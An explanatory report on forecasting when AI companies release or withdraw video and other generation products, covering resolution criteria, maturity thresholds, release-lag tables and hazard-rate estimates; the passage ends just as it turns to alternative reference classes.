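# Predicting which kinds of AI output developers will take up, and when, with video generation as the main case

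## Output types, developers and the stages from research to withdrawal

Nearly all companies that develop generative AI offer text. Some also offer images, speech, music, video or interactive worlds, and the mix changes as companies add and drop products. Their choices about video can differ widely. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, showed a video generator called Sora in February 2024 and closed it in 2026. Google kept building video models over the same period and released its latest on November 5, 2026 (Nangia, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with those of both companies, has never released a video model.

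All three could read the same research and hire from the same pool of engineers, so the state of the technology cannot by itself explain the difference. Predicting such choices involves asking which developers will release their own model, when each will do so, and when the output will be mature. People often merge these three questions when they talk about "when AI video arrives". Video is technically mature for a given use once outputs reliably meet a stated standard of quality, length and control. It is commercially mature once the product is generally available, customers buy it repeatedly and it covers its running cost.

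A forecaster could have predicted the progress of video generation correctly and still been wrong about what OpenAI and Anthropic would do with it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) presented the second model as more physically accurate and controllable than earlier systems, with synchronized dialogue and sound effects. Six months later, the company announced that it was closing Sora. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus, and Sora was using a significant amount of computing power. According to Znews' *Cha đẻ Claude chê 'rác AI' tạo video*, Anthropic acknowledged in its share filing of October 2026 that image and video generation have commercial potential, but it is putting its resources elsewhere.

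### What counts as a modality, and as having one

A modality is a kind of input or output that an AI system handles, such as text, images, speech, music or video. Inputs and outputs need to be counted separately because they can differ within one system. The first Gemini Omni model, which Google launched in May 2026, accepted text, images, audio and video but produced only video, with image and audio output to come later, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model*. Claude can analyse a photograph but cannot generate one. The forecasts discussed here are nearly always about output.

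The file format of an output is a poor guide to whether the developer has a model for that type of output. MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Can Now Create Interactive Visuals Directly in Conversations* (2026) explained that Claude draws charts and diagrams by writing HTML and SVG, code that a browser turns into a picture. Dastin and Jayaprakash's *Anthropic launches dashboard, animation tools for Claude*, for Reuters, reported that in October 2026 Anthropic added Claude Motion, a tool for making editable animations that users can export as video files. According to a later account in Znews, Claude still could not directly generate photographs or video from a prompt. Claude can therefore produce a video file although Anthropic has no video model, so a carelessly worded forecast could resolve the wrong way.

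From here on, an entry means a developer's first release of its own model for a modality to outside users. Renting another company's model does not count. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that the company could rent an image or video model if it needed one. Its customers might hardly notice the difference, but the difference is large for a forecast because renting takes neither a research team nor a training run. According to Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?*, Adobe offered Sora 2 as a partner model in its Firefly software. It lost the model when OpenAI closed the service.

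Interactive worlds are closely related to video but are a separate modality. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a video world model as one that predicts future video from earlier video and from actions, which may be key presses, camera movements or commands to a robot. A long, plausible clip does not meet this definition because nothing in it responds to the viewer. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (Yue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats video generation and world models as stages of one progression, from clips of two to five seconds towards real-time simulation. The later stages are a proposal about where the field will go, and some of the survey's authors work on Kling, a commercial video generator. Still, the link between video and world simulation affects how to interpret a withdrawal. When OpenAI closed Sora, it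 told reporters that the team would continue research on world simulation for robotics (Engadget, *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). The closure still counts as an exit because the products were withdrawn, regardless of any later research.

### The stages from paper to withdrawal

What separates one stage in the life of a product from another is what outsiders can do with it.

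| Stage | What outsiders can do | Example from video |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Read about the method and look at samples | Meta's and Google's text-to-video systems, late 2022 |
| Demonstration | Watch outputs that the developer selected | Sora, February 2024 |
| Limited access | Use the product by invitation or from a waiting list | Filmmakers trying Sora at OpenAI's invitation, early 2024 |
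| General availability | Use the product without an invitation, in the countries served | Sora Turbo, December 2024 |
| Developer interface | Build the model into their own software and pay by use | Sora 2, October 6, 2025 |
| Withdrawal | Export old work for a time | Sora's app and website, April 26, 2026; its developer interface, September 24, 2026 |

The early examples come from MIT Technology Review's *What's next for generative video*, which described the output of 2022 as grainy, glitchy and only a few seconds long. VentureBeat reported that Sora was released as Sora Turbo ten months after its preview. TechInformed took the opening date of the developer interface (API) from OpenAI's change log, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives the closing dates.

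Developers do not always follow the stages in this order, and some skip stages. Google released the first Omni model to users in May 2026 and promised the developer interface within weeks. The labels sellers give these stages can also mislead. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026) calls the November release the first Omni model to reach general availability, but customers were already paying for its predecessor, and the 30% cut is measured from that earlier price. The Decoder's *Google adds image-to-video and Veo 3 Fast to the Gemini API* (2025) shows that Google labelled parts of its Veo 3 service a "paid preview" in July 2025, when any developer with a billing account could buy them. A model should therefore be counted as available once customers can use it without an invitation, which can be months before the seller's label changes.

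### How a video generator works

Most large generators combine two techniques. Diffusion produces the picture by removing noise step by step, and a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, does the removing. The account of Sora in *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* and the more general one by Fan and colleagues agree on the main parts:

1. An encoder network compresses video into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent representation. Working on this array rather than on pixels makes high resolution affordable.
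2. The system divides the array into patches, small blocks that each cover part of the picture over a short stretch of time. Each patch becomes a token, the counterpart of the word fragments in a language model.
3. The transformer receives noisy tokens together with the user's prompt and estimates the clean ones. The system repeats this over many steps, with a little less noise each time.
4. A decoder network turns the clean tokens back into frames.
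5. Sound comes either from a separate model afterwards or from the same system. Veo 3 was Google's first model to produce picture and synchronized sound from one text prompt.

Engineers need the encoder mainly for training. They compress real clips, add noise to the result and adjust the transformer until it can recover the original. The clips also need good descriptions, and OpenAI trained a separate captioning model to write more detailed ones for Sora. When a customer types a prompt, there is no clip to compress, so the process starts from random noise, which is why the same prompt gives a different clip every time. Gary Lipkowitz, head of the animation company Vyond, told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that this was like rolling dice, and thought it ruled the technology out for most corporate video teams.

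A related method, flow matching, replaces the removal of noise with a path from noise to video. In the notation of Fan and colleagues the path obeys

d**x**/dλ = v(**x**, λ, **c**)

where **x** is the current state of the clip, λ marks how far along the path it is, and **c** holds the prompt and any other conditions. The network supplies v, the direction in which to move next. A computer has to follow the path in finite steps, and each step takes at least one full run of the network over the whole clip.

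That repetition accounts for most of the computation. An eight-second clip at 24 frames a second and 720p resolution, the default for Veo 3 in 2025, has 192 frames and about 177 million pixels. If the encoder shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold, and each patch covers a two-by-two area of what is left, the clip becomes 172,800 tokens. Open video models use ratios like these. Over 50 steps the transformer processes 8.6 million tokens, about 12,000 times as many as a language model generates for a 500-word text answer, which has perhaps 700 tokens, each generated once. Attention, the operation by which a transformer compares tokens with one another, widens the gap because the computation it needs in its standard form rises with the square of the number of tokens.

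Token counts don't measure cost directly, though. Language models are often larger than video models, and many now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Both factors narrow the cost gap between video and text. The Week's *OpenAI* relayed estimates that a ten-second Sora video cost 2,000 times as much as a text output, but it gave no method, so the figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude at best.

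Engineers can also cut the number of steps or change the order in which the model generates frames. A standard diffusion model processes the whole clip at once, which helps keep a face or a room consistent throughout but makes the user wait. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* describes an alternative called CausVid, in which a slow standard model trains a faster one to predict each frame from the frames before it. Interactive worlds need a similar frame-by-frame method because later frames depend on keys the player has not yet pressed.

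### The main developers in late 2026

Google has the best-documented record of steady releases. Android Central's *Google's Veo 2 becomes widely available as it teases Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2025) reported that Google opened Veo 2 to developers in April 2025, with clips of up to eight seconds. Google followed with Veo 3, which added sound, that July. Omni 1.2 Flash makes clips of up to 15 seconds at $0.07 a second. Mediasat adds that Google admits it still has trouble with fast sports action and complex physics.

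Accounts differ on which competitors remained after OpenAI's exit from video generation with Sora. The Keyword called Google's Veo effectively the only large-scale video platform remaining, though it also mentioned a limited beta of Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance. That claim looks too strong, since Creative Bloq named Runway and Kuaishou's Kling among the surviving competitors that same month, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* later described xAI as having pressed ahead alongside Google. The title of that last article indicates that OpenAI's exit may not be permanent.

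The table gives each developer's position with a date where one matters. The older the date, the less it settles about December 2026.

| Developer | What it is | Position in video |
|---|---|---|
| Google | US search and cloud company; Gemini models | Sells Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (November 2026) |
| OpenAI | US developer of ChatGPT | Withdrew Sora in 2026; reportedly planned a revival (October 2026) |
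| Anthropic | US developer of Claude | No image or video model; offers diagrams and editable animations |
| xAI | US developer of Grok; part of SpaceX | Continued with video after OpenAI withdrew |
| Meta | US owner of Facebook and Instagram | Early text-to-video research in 2022; demonstrated Movie Gen in 2024 |
| ByteDance | Chinese company behind TikTok | Seedance 2.0 in limited beta (February 2026) |
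| Kuaishou | Chinese short-video platform | Competing with Kling (March 2026) |
| MiniMax | Chinese developer of text, speech and video models | Hailuo video models since 2024 |
| Runway | US specialist in video generation | Among the first in 2022; still competing in March 2026 |
| Black Forest Labs | German specialist in image generation | FLUX image models since 2024; named text-to-video as its next aim that year |

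xAI's place in the table comes with a change of ownership: SpaceX had acquired it by the time of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, in June 2026. A developer's record from before such a change may say less about what it will do afterwards.

Forecasters can calculate base rates from records like these. A base rate is how often an event happened in a reference class, which is the set of past cases the forecaster judges similar enough to use. If 3 of 12 comparable image developers had released a video model within two years, the base rate for that step would be 25%.

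The usual measure of model quality is a preference rating, often called Elo after the chess system, computed from blind comparisons in which people choose the better of two outputs. On the standard scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 comparisons in 100. These ratings rank models against each other but don't show whether any of them is good enough to sell.

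## Writing a question about entry or maturity that can be settled

Two people who saw the same events could give opposite answers to "Will Anthropic get into video?" One could say yes because Claude already exports video files, and the other could say no because Anthropic has no video model. Forecasters avoid this by writing resolution criteria, which specify in advance what events count as a Yes, by what date, and according to which source.

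Writing the criteria for a question about entry requires seven choices: whose model, what output, which stage, which countries, what price or plan, which source to use to settle the question, and what happens if the developer renames or withdraws the product. OpenAI's release of Sora on December 9, 2024 shows how much these choices affect the answer. The answers below draw mainly on OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), which listed who could use the product.

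| Question about December 9, 2024 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Could an adult in the US use Sora with a paid ChatGPT Plus plan? | Yes |
| Could an adult in the US use it without paying? | No |
| Could a customer in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area use it? | No |
| Could a company use it through a ChatGPT Team or Enterprise plan? | No |
| Could programmers build it into their own software? | No; that became possible in October 2025, with Sora 2 |
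| Had OpenAI released the model it showed in February? | Arguable; it released a faster version, Sora Turbo |

### The seven choices

If a question depends on whose model counts, it should use the word "own" and state how it treats subsidiaries. For example, a question about SpaceX should state whether models from xAI, which SpaceX owns, count. The criteria should also describe how the system makes the picture, since a file format reveals little. "Video in which a neural network generates the frames" excludes a slide show saved as a video file.

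The release stage is harder to specify. On Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, 368 traders bet on whether OpenAI would make Sora available to the general public by the end of 2024. Under the rules, which Struct reproduces, an open beta or an open rolling waiting list counted, but a closed beta did not. Read literally, the rules would have settled the market as Yes even if OpenAI had only opened a waiting list on December 31. General availability, as defined here, is a stricter test because it allows no waiting list, so the market's price was at best an upper limit on its probability.

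Polymarket later had the same problem with its own product. Traders bet more than $59 million on whether the company would launch its US platform before the end of 2025. In November it opened the platform to a small group of testers, and according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025), traders could not agree whether that made it "live". The dispute went to a blockchain vote. A definition of entry must also address limited testing, because filmmakers were using Sora at OpenAI's invitation months before December 2024. Testers picked by the developer should not count as outside users, because a private trial would then count as an entry.

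A question can usually specify countries and plans in one clause, such as "any adult in the United States, on any plan, free or paid". Leaving the plan unspecified can cause trouble when the question is settled. *How much will it cost to generate 10 minutes of video*, a question on the play-money site Manifold, asked about Sora at 720p and offered $1, $5, $25 and $125 as answers. Two months before Sora's release, the question's creator indicated that the answer would be $25 if a ChatGPT Plus subscription provided about ten minutes of video. The question settled at $125, probably because a month of Plus provided less than ten minutes at 720p. The plan allowed up to 50 clips a month at 480p and fewer at 720p.

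The person who settles the question also needs access to the product. Manifold's *How many seconds will Sora take to generate 10 seconds of video?* required a test at 1080p. Its creator then found that this probably meant buying the $200-a-month Pro plan, and asked whether someone else would run the test.

Sources can disagree even about a public launch. Human Progress' *OpenAI Makes AI Video Generator Sora Publicly Available in US* quotes the Guardian as saying that anyone in the US could now use Sora, but OpenAI's announcement limited access to paying adults. A question about free access would have resolved wrongly if it had relied on the Guardian. Question writers should rely on the developer's documentation first and press reports second, and should save a copy of the documentation because developers edit their pages.

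OpenAI did that when it withdrew Sora. The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* noted that OpenAI's farewell message first named "Sora" and was then edited to say "the Sora app". By then the name covered a model, its successor and an app. The app closed in April 2026 and the developer interface in September, so "Will OpenAI withdraw Sora by June 30, 2026?" has two defensible answers. If the withdrawal is counted as an exit, it dates from September, when the last product closed.

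A few exact details are enough to make a question about a narrow event possible to settle. Struct's *Will Sora be the #1 free app* records a Polymarket question that specified the country, the app store, the chart, the hour and the web page on which to check the ranking. Two people following those instructions would almost certainly get the same answer.

### A release that did not close its question

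A question with good criteria can remain open after the event if nobody applies them. Metaculus, a site where members submit forecasts without betting money, opened *When will OpenAI publicly release Sora, its text-to-video model?* (2024) in April 2024. When the question had 15 forecasters, their median date was February 9, 2025. OpenAI released Sora two months before that date, but in July 2025 the question was still open, with 20 forecasters and a median of July 11, 2025. By October the estimate was later than December 30, 2025, the last date on the question's scale.

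The reason the question stayed open is unknown. Its criteria may have required something that the December release lacked, such as access in Europe, or the site's staff may simply not have closed it. The drift of the median is consistent with both explanations, because forecasters have a reason to predict later dates when a question stays open long after the event. Their scores depend on the date the site eventually records, whatever they believe about Sora. In July 2025, a quarter of the probability was on dates before April 4, which had passed three months earlier. Some members had probably stopped updating, or expected the site to settle the question with a past date.

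Sora had already been on sale for seven months by July, so the July figure was no use as a forecast of its arrival. Before using a median from an open question, a forecaster should check whether the event has already happened.

### Three hard cases for "entry"

Claude Motion, the animation tool Anthropic launched in October 2026, is the simplest of the three. According to Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026), Claude writes code that animates text, charts, shapes and images, and the tool uses no video generation model. It therefore does not count as an entry into video.

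Users can keep working on the animation in other companies' software. *Runway is in Claude Motion* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes sending it to Runway and adding generated footage there. The finished video may then contain both the animation and footage from a model that Anthropic did not make.

The Runway marketplace listing is a harder case because Anthropic takes part in the sale. In October 2026 Runway's video, image and audio tools went on sale through Anthropic's store for business customers (gen-ai.news, *Runway Joins Claude Marketplace*, 2026). Customers can buy partners' products there with money they have already committed to Anthropic (Anthropic, *Claude Marketplace*), and Anthropic handles the invoices (VentureBeat, *Anthropic launches Claude Marketplace*). Anthropic is still only a reseller, and perhaps an unpaid one. Techzine's *Anthropic launches Claude-powered app marketplace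 without taking a cut* found no sign of a commission when the store opened.

Counting resale as entry would also have the odd result that OpenAI re-entered video generation less than a week after closing Sora's developer interface. Five days after the closure, gen-ai.news' *Runway Joins the OpenAI Marketplace* (2026) reported that OpenAI's marketplace was offering video models from Runway and ByteDance.

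The third case has not happened yet. In October 2026 OpenAI was reportedly in talks to license Sora to a new company whose founders include Bill Peebles, the former head of Sora research. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relayed that the company might or might not receive Sora's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but would be able to customize the model substantially. Infobae's *Hollywood sería el próximo destino de Sora* (2026) adds that the company aims to develop its own video models.

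Whether a customized Sora would be the new company's "own" model depends on a rule that most questions leave out. A practical rule is that a model belongs to the developer that carried out its main training run. The new company would then enter video only when it released a model it had trained from the start. This rule excludes companies that build on someone else's model, even if they do a lot of further training, so a forecaster interested in them would need to count them separately. It follows the same reasoning as the exclusion of rented models. The licence alone would not bring OpenAI back into video either, because OpenAI would have to offer a video model to customers in general again.

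### Thresholds for maturity

An entry happens on a particular day, but maturity depends on the thresholds the forecaster chooses. The thresholds below are for a 15-second social media advertisement with speech, and other uses need different ones. The first four rows define technical maturity, and commercial maturity requires the other four.

| Measure | Threshold | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
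| Length | 15 seconds in a single generation | Developer's documentation |
| Resolution | 1080p in the file the customer receives | Properties of the file |
| Sound | Speech and effects in time with the picture, from the same request | Viewers' judgement |
| Failure rate | At most 20% of first attempts | 400 prompts that the developer has not seen |
| Availability | Any US business can buy it without an invitation | Developer's documentation |
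| Price | At most $10 per usable minute | List price divided by the share of usable clips |
| Repeat use | At least 50% of paying businesses still pay six months later | Company filing or audited figures |
| Running cost | Sales exceed the cost of running the product for four quarters | Company filing |

One product has to meet all the technical thresholds at once. Otherwise, someone could count the first Sora's 20-second clips together with the sound in Google's Veo 3 and declare video generation mature in 2025, even though neither product met both requirements.

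The question needs to specify a failure rate because a single success is weak evidence of reliability. Manifold's *Can Sora make an accurate clock before 2025?* had a good, measurable test, a generated clock that correctly counts 20 seconds, but one success by anyone would have been enough for a yes. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt and its users make 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^5000, or 99.3%, even though no advertiser could rely on that model for clocks.

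The prompts also have to be new to the developer. Under Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?*, a commenter pointed out that someone could train a system to return the same real video of a dog whatever the prompt. The question's author had included a clause on the "spirit" of the question to cover such gaps, but new prompts address this one directly. Three viewers can then judge each clip against a written list of faults, such as a missing object, an impossible movement or speech out of time with the lips. A clip fails if at least two of them vote to fail it.

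The number of prompts matters too. A model with a true success rate of 78% should miss the 80% threshold, but by luck it would pass a test of 100 prompts about 36% of the time and a test of 400 prompts about 18% of the time.

Small changes to these numbers can reverse the answer. Google's Omni 1.2 Flash, which makes clips of up to 15 seconds, meets the length threshold. It would fail a 20-second threshold, although OpenAI offered clips that long in 2024. The answer can also depend on which file's resolution counts. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* (2026) describes a mode of ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 that makes 480p drafts and enhances the chosen one to 1080p or 4K. This mode passes only if the criteria refer to the file the customer receives rather than the original generation.

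A question about price has to account for the failure rate, because customers also pay for the clips they throw away. If *p* is the price per second and *s* is the share of clips that are usable, a usable minute costs 60*p*/*s*. At Omni's $0.07 a second, that is $5.25 when 80% of clips are usable and $16.80 when only 25% are. Omni meets the $10 limit if at least 42% of its clips are usable. Lowering the limit to $5 would double the required share to 84%. The formula leaves out the wages of whoever checks the clips, which may well exceed the price of generating them.

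Repeat use is the hardest measure to obtain, and the figures that companies publish can mislead. In *The Next Phase of Enterprise Video Generation*, Holcombe (2026), Runway's chief revenue officer, put the company's net revenue retention above 300%. This measure takes the customers a company had a year ago and divides what they pay now by what they paid then. If ten customers paid $100 each, nine left and the tenth now pays $3,000, retention is 300%. Holcombe mentions one very large company whose use grew more than 17-fold, so much of Runway's figure could come from a few customers. The threshold above counts customers for this reason.

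Few developers publish what a single product costs to run, so a question can use survival as a substitute, for instance by requiring that the product still be on sale after a set time. Twelve months would be too short, because OpenAI sold Sora for 15 months before announcing its closure. Twenty-four months would have excluded Sora, though a rich company can subsidize a product for longer than that. If the criteria rely on company filings, they should also state what happens when no filing gives the figure. Voiding the question is better than resolving it No, which would treat an undisclosed figure as a failure.

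### A model question

The following question applies these choices to Anthropic.

> Will Anthropic release its own video generation model by December 31, 2027?
>
> 1. The answer is Yes if, after December 5, 2026 and before midnight Eastern Time at the end of December 31, 2027, any adult or any business in the United States can use such a model without an invitation or waiting list. Any plan counts, at any price. A beta counts if every customer on a plan can use it, but not if Anthropic selects the testers.
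> 2. The model is Anthropic's own if Anthropic, or a company it controls, did the main training run. Models that Anthropic rents, resells or adapts from another company's weights do not count. If Anthropic buys a video company, that company's models count from the day the purchase is complete.
> 3. The model must accept a text prompt and return at least five seconds of video, at 480p or higher, with frames generated by a neural network. Animations that Claude makes by writing code do not count, whatever the file format. Interactive worlds do not count.
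> 4. The person settling the question relies on Anthropic's product documentation or, if that leaves doubt, on matching reports from two of Reuters, the Associated Press and Bloomberg, and saves a dated copy of the evidence.
> 5. The product can have any name. Customers must have access for at least seven days in a row. If Anthropic withdraws the model after that, the answer remains Yes.
> 6. The person settling the question closes it once customers have had the seven days of access required by rule 5, and records the first day of access as the release date. If no release qualifies, the answer is No.

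## Counting past entries and measuring how long they took

After settling the wording of a question, the forecaster can count how often similar events have happened and measure how long they took. The record is short and patchy because developers rarely publish a history of which features they made available and to whom. One exception is Google's public log for the Gemini developer interface, which lists dated changes going back to December 2023 (Google, 2026). Most of the other dates below come from press reports and OpenAI's announcements.

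The lag in the last column runs from the first public showing to general availability on any plan. An asterisk marks a date from press coverage or other secondary sources. The other dates come from the developers' own pages.

| Model | Output | First shown | Earlier access | Open to customers | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 (OpenAI) | Images | April 6, 2022* | Waiting list | September 28, 2022* | 175 |
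| Make-A-Video (Meta) | Video | Late 2022* | None known | Not released | Over 1,430 |
| Imagen Video (Google) | Video | Late 2022* | None known | Not released | Over 1,430 |
| Sora (OpenAI) | Video | February 15, 2024* | Safety testers, filmmakers | December 9, 2024 | 298 |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Speech in a copied voice | March 29, 2024 | Chosen partners | Not by October 2026 | Over 940 |
| GPT-4o images (OpenAI) | Images | May 13, 2024 | None known | March 25, 2025 | 316 |
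| Veo (Google) | Video | May 14, 2024* | Waiting list | April 9, 2025, as Veo 2 | At most 330 |
| Genie 2 (Google) | Interactive worlds | December 4, 2024 | None known | Not released | Over 730 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash images (Google) | Images | December 11, 2024 | None known | March 12, 2025 | 91 |
| Veo 3 (Google) | Video with sound | May 20, 2025* | None | Same day* | 0 |
| Genie 3 (Google) | Interactive worlds | August 5, 2025 | Trusted testers | January 29, 2026 | 177 |
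| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Google) | Images | August 26, 2025 | None | Same day | 0 |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | Video with sound | September 30, 2025 | Invited app users | October 6, 2025* | 6 |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | Video with sound | October 15, 2025 | None | Same day | 0 |
| Lyria 3 (Google) | Music | Unknown | Unknown | By March 25, 2026 | Unknown |
| Gemini Omni Flash (Google) | Video with sound | May 19, 2026* | None | Same day | 0 |
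| Genie 4 (Google) | Interactive worlds | October 27, 2026* | Trusted testers | November 18, 2026* | 22 |

Make-A-Video and Imagen Video first appeared as research papers, which Gwern.net's *‘video generation’ directory* lists under 2022. Most of the commercial products began with an announcement and samples, so the table has no separate column for papers.

### Rows that depend on a judgement

The lag measured for Gemini Omni depends heavily on which release stage a question uses. SiliconANGLE (2026) dates the unveiling to May 19, 2026, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* says the rollout to paying AI subscribers worldwide began that day. Developers got access on June 30, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* gives the same release date for business customers. Google's log first uses the label "generally available" for version 1.1, on August 27, although Mediasat reported that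 version 1.2 was the first to receive it, on November 5. These dates give lags of 0, 42, 100 and 170 days. The table uses the May 19 rollout because subscribers needed no invitation.

A question that depends on Google's "generally available" label needs its own count. Google's log dates both the preview and the label for six image and video models. The median wait was 56 days, and the range was 37 to 189. Music took 162 days, from the Lyria 3 preview to the release of Lyria 3.5. Text-to-speech took 490 days from the first preview to the first model with the label. Some previews never get the label. Google scheduled the Gemini 2.0 image preview for shutdown in November 2025 without having declared it generally available.

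OpenAI showed Sora 2 and released it on the same day, but only to invited users in the US and Canada. The app still required an invitation code five weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings Sora Video-Generating App to Android Devices* (2025). The six-day lag runs from the release to October 6, when developers could first buy access to the model.

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) listed images among the model's outputs, and *Faster, Cheaper Multimodality*, a summary of the launch, described the feature as coming soon. But OpenAI didn't release it until 316 days after the announcement, with *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025). Free users waited about another week because of heavy demand, according to *OpenAI lets everyone try its viral image tool* (Gülen, 2025).

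The table lists Voice Engine as a capability that OpenAI held back, not as the company's entry into speech, because the same model already produced the preset voices in OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes a model developed in late 2022 that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample. OpenAI tested it privately from late 2023 and declined to release it widely because of the risk of misuse. It broadened access in December 2025 but still limited custom voices to eligible customers (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). In October 2026, customers who wanted a voice made from a recording had to contact the sales team, according to OpenAI's documentation. By then, any developer could create a voice from a written description.

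### Why unreleased models stay in the count

Twelve of the models in the table have a known lag, with a median of 57 days and a range of 0 to 330. A forecaster who used only these lags would expect the next demonstration to become a product within about two months.

That figure leaves out the four models that never reached customers. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that observation ended before the event happened, so we know only the minimum length of each wait. Dropping them biases the estimate downwards, because the longest waits are the most likely to be unfinished. Including the four brings the total to 16 cases and raises the median to 176 days, about three times the earlier figure.

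The calculation is easy here because all four unreleased models have already gone longer without release than any released model did, so they can be ranked as the longest lags even though their final lags are unknown. When some models were shown only recently, the usual tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each lag where a release occurred, it calculates the fraction of models still waiting that were released at that point, then lowers the estimated share unreleased by that fraction. A model shown last month and still unreleased is included only in the calculations for lags of up to one month.

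Two of the four, Genie 2 and Imagen Video, will almost certainly never be released, because Google replaced them and opened Genie 3 and Veo instead. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the question. "Will Google release Genie 2?" resolves No, but "When will Google open an interactive world model?" resolves to January 29, 2026, when *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced access for US subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan. That was 421 days after Google DeepMind (2024) showed Genie 2 and 177 days after Google DeepMind (2025) showed Genie 3.

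### Whether the wait has become shorter

The lags fell sharply after 2024. The median is 330 days for the nine models first shown before 2025, including the unreleased ones, and zero for the seven later models with a known lag. If the lag were unrelated to the date of showing, shuffling the 16 lags at random would give a split this uneven about once in 2,900 tries. The evidence is weaker than that, because Google made most of the later models and its decisions are not independent of one another.

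Much of the fall also comes from a change in what developers were releasing. Most of the later models succeeded a product that was already on sale, and within each product line the successor came out much faster:

| Product line | Lag of the first product to open | Lag of a later one |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | 298 days | 6 days (Sora 2) |
| Veo | At most 330 days | 0 days (Veo 3) |
| Genie | 177 days | 22 days (Genie 4) |

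A developer with a product already has the website, billing, safety filters and computing capacity, so it can connect a new model to them quickly. For example, The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reported that Google limited Genie 4 to a few trusted testers when it announced the model. Three weeks later, Google added it to the existing Project Genie service, according to *Genie 4 is now available*. Developers got access the next day, according to Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*. Subscribers to a cheaper plan could only join a waiting list, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026).

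The time from announcement to release shows no clear trend for developers' first products in a modality. DALL·E 2 took 175 days in 2022, Sora and Veo took about 300 in 2024, and Genie 3 took 177 in 2025 and 2026. Six to eleven months is therefore a better starting estimate than zero for a developer that demonstrates its first model in a new modality. This estimate rests on four cases, only one of them from after 2024, and a newcomer could follow the current practice of announcing and releasing on the same day.

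That habit makes entries harder to predict. Forecasters had ten months' notice of Sora's release from its demonstration, but when a model has a lag of zero, they have to rely on other evidence.

### How soon rivals followed

Large developers have tended to follow each other within about four months. Google opened Veo 2 to developers 121 days after OpenAI released Sora. For video with sound, OpenAI's Sora 2 became available to developers 139 days after Google released Veo 3. For images generated by the chat model itself, the gap was 13 days. Google opened that feature first, although OpenAI had announced it seven months before Google did.

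The large developers were slower to follow specialists. ARY News' *OpenAI releases text-to-video model Sora for ChatGPT Plus and Pro users* lists Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, which dates from 2023, among Sora's competitors. OpenAI therefore released Sora at least 11 months after Stability AI's model. A forecaster who measures from Sora's release would wrongly conclude that OpenAI led the market.

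These gaps cover only the rivals that did follow. Anthropic still had not released a video model 726 days after Sora's release, as of December 5, 2026. "Rivals follow within four months" fairly summarizes how Google and OpenAI responded to each other, but it is a poor forecast for a company that may never release a video model.

### Turning the count into a probability

The hazard rate takes account of companies that have not entered. It is the number of entries divided by the developer-years at risk, which is the total time that developers in the reference class could have entered but had not:

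*h* = entries / developer-years at risk

Each developer adds time until the day it enters, or until the present if it has not entered. Those that have not entered (the censored cases) therefore lower the rate, as they should.

To get from a rate to a probability, divide the forecast period *t* into *n* short intervals. If the rate is constant, the chance of no entry in one interval is about 1 − *ht*/*n*, and the chance of no entry in any of them is (1 − *ht*/*n*)^*n*. As the intervals shrink, this approaches exp(−*ht*). Hence

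P(entry within *t*) = 1 − exp(−*ht*)

To forecast whether Anthropic will release its own video model by December 31, 2027, one could use a reference class of Anthropic and its two main competitors, OpenAI and Google. Time to entry can be measured from January 1, 2023, since papers from Meta and Google had by then shown that text-to-video generation was possible.

1. OpenAI was at risk until December 9, 2024, or 1.94 years.
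2. Google was at risk until April 9, 2025, or 2.27 years.
3. Anthropic was still at risk on December 5, 2026, after 3.93 years.
4. Two entries in 8.13 developer-years give *h* = 0.246 a year.
5. The forecast period is 1.07 years, so P = 1 − exp(−0.246 × 1.07) = 23%.

The exit rate can be calculated the same way, counting each developer's time from the day it entered. OpenAI sold video generation for 1.79 years before its last product closed, and Google had sold it for 1.66 years by December 5, 2026. One exit in 3.45 developer-years is a rate of 0.29 exits per developer-year, or a 25% chance that a developer exits within a year. Google retired Veo 2 and Veo 3 from its developer interface in June 2026, but this does not count as an exit because it continued to sell newer video models.

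The formula assumes that the rate stays constant, and for some events it does not. Counting from each model's first demonstration, the table contains 12 releases in 16.3 model-years. That rate implies a 52% chance of release within a year, but 12 of the 16 models (75%) were released within a year, all of them in the first 330 days. After that point, the other four went a combined 8.8 years without a release. A model still unreleased a year after its demonstration should therefore get a much lower probability of release than the formula gives.

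### How the reference class changes the answer

The 23% for Anthropic depends on who is in the class and when the clock starts. Other defensible choices give quite different results:

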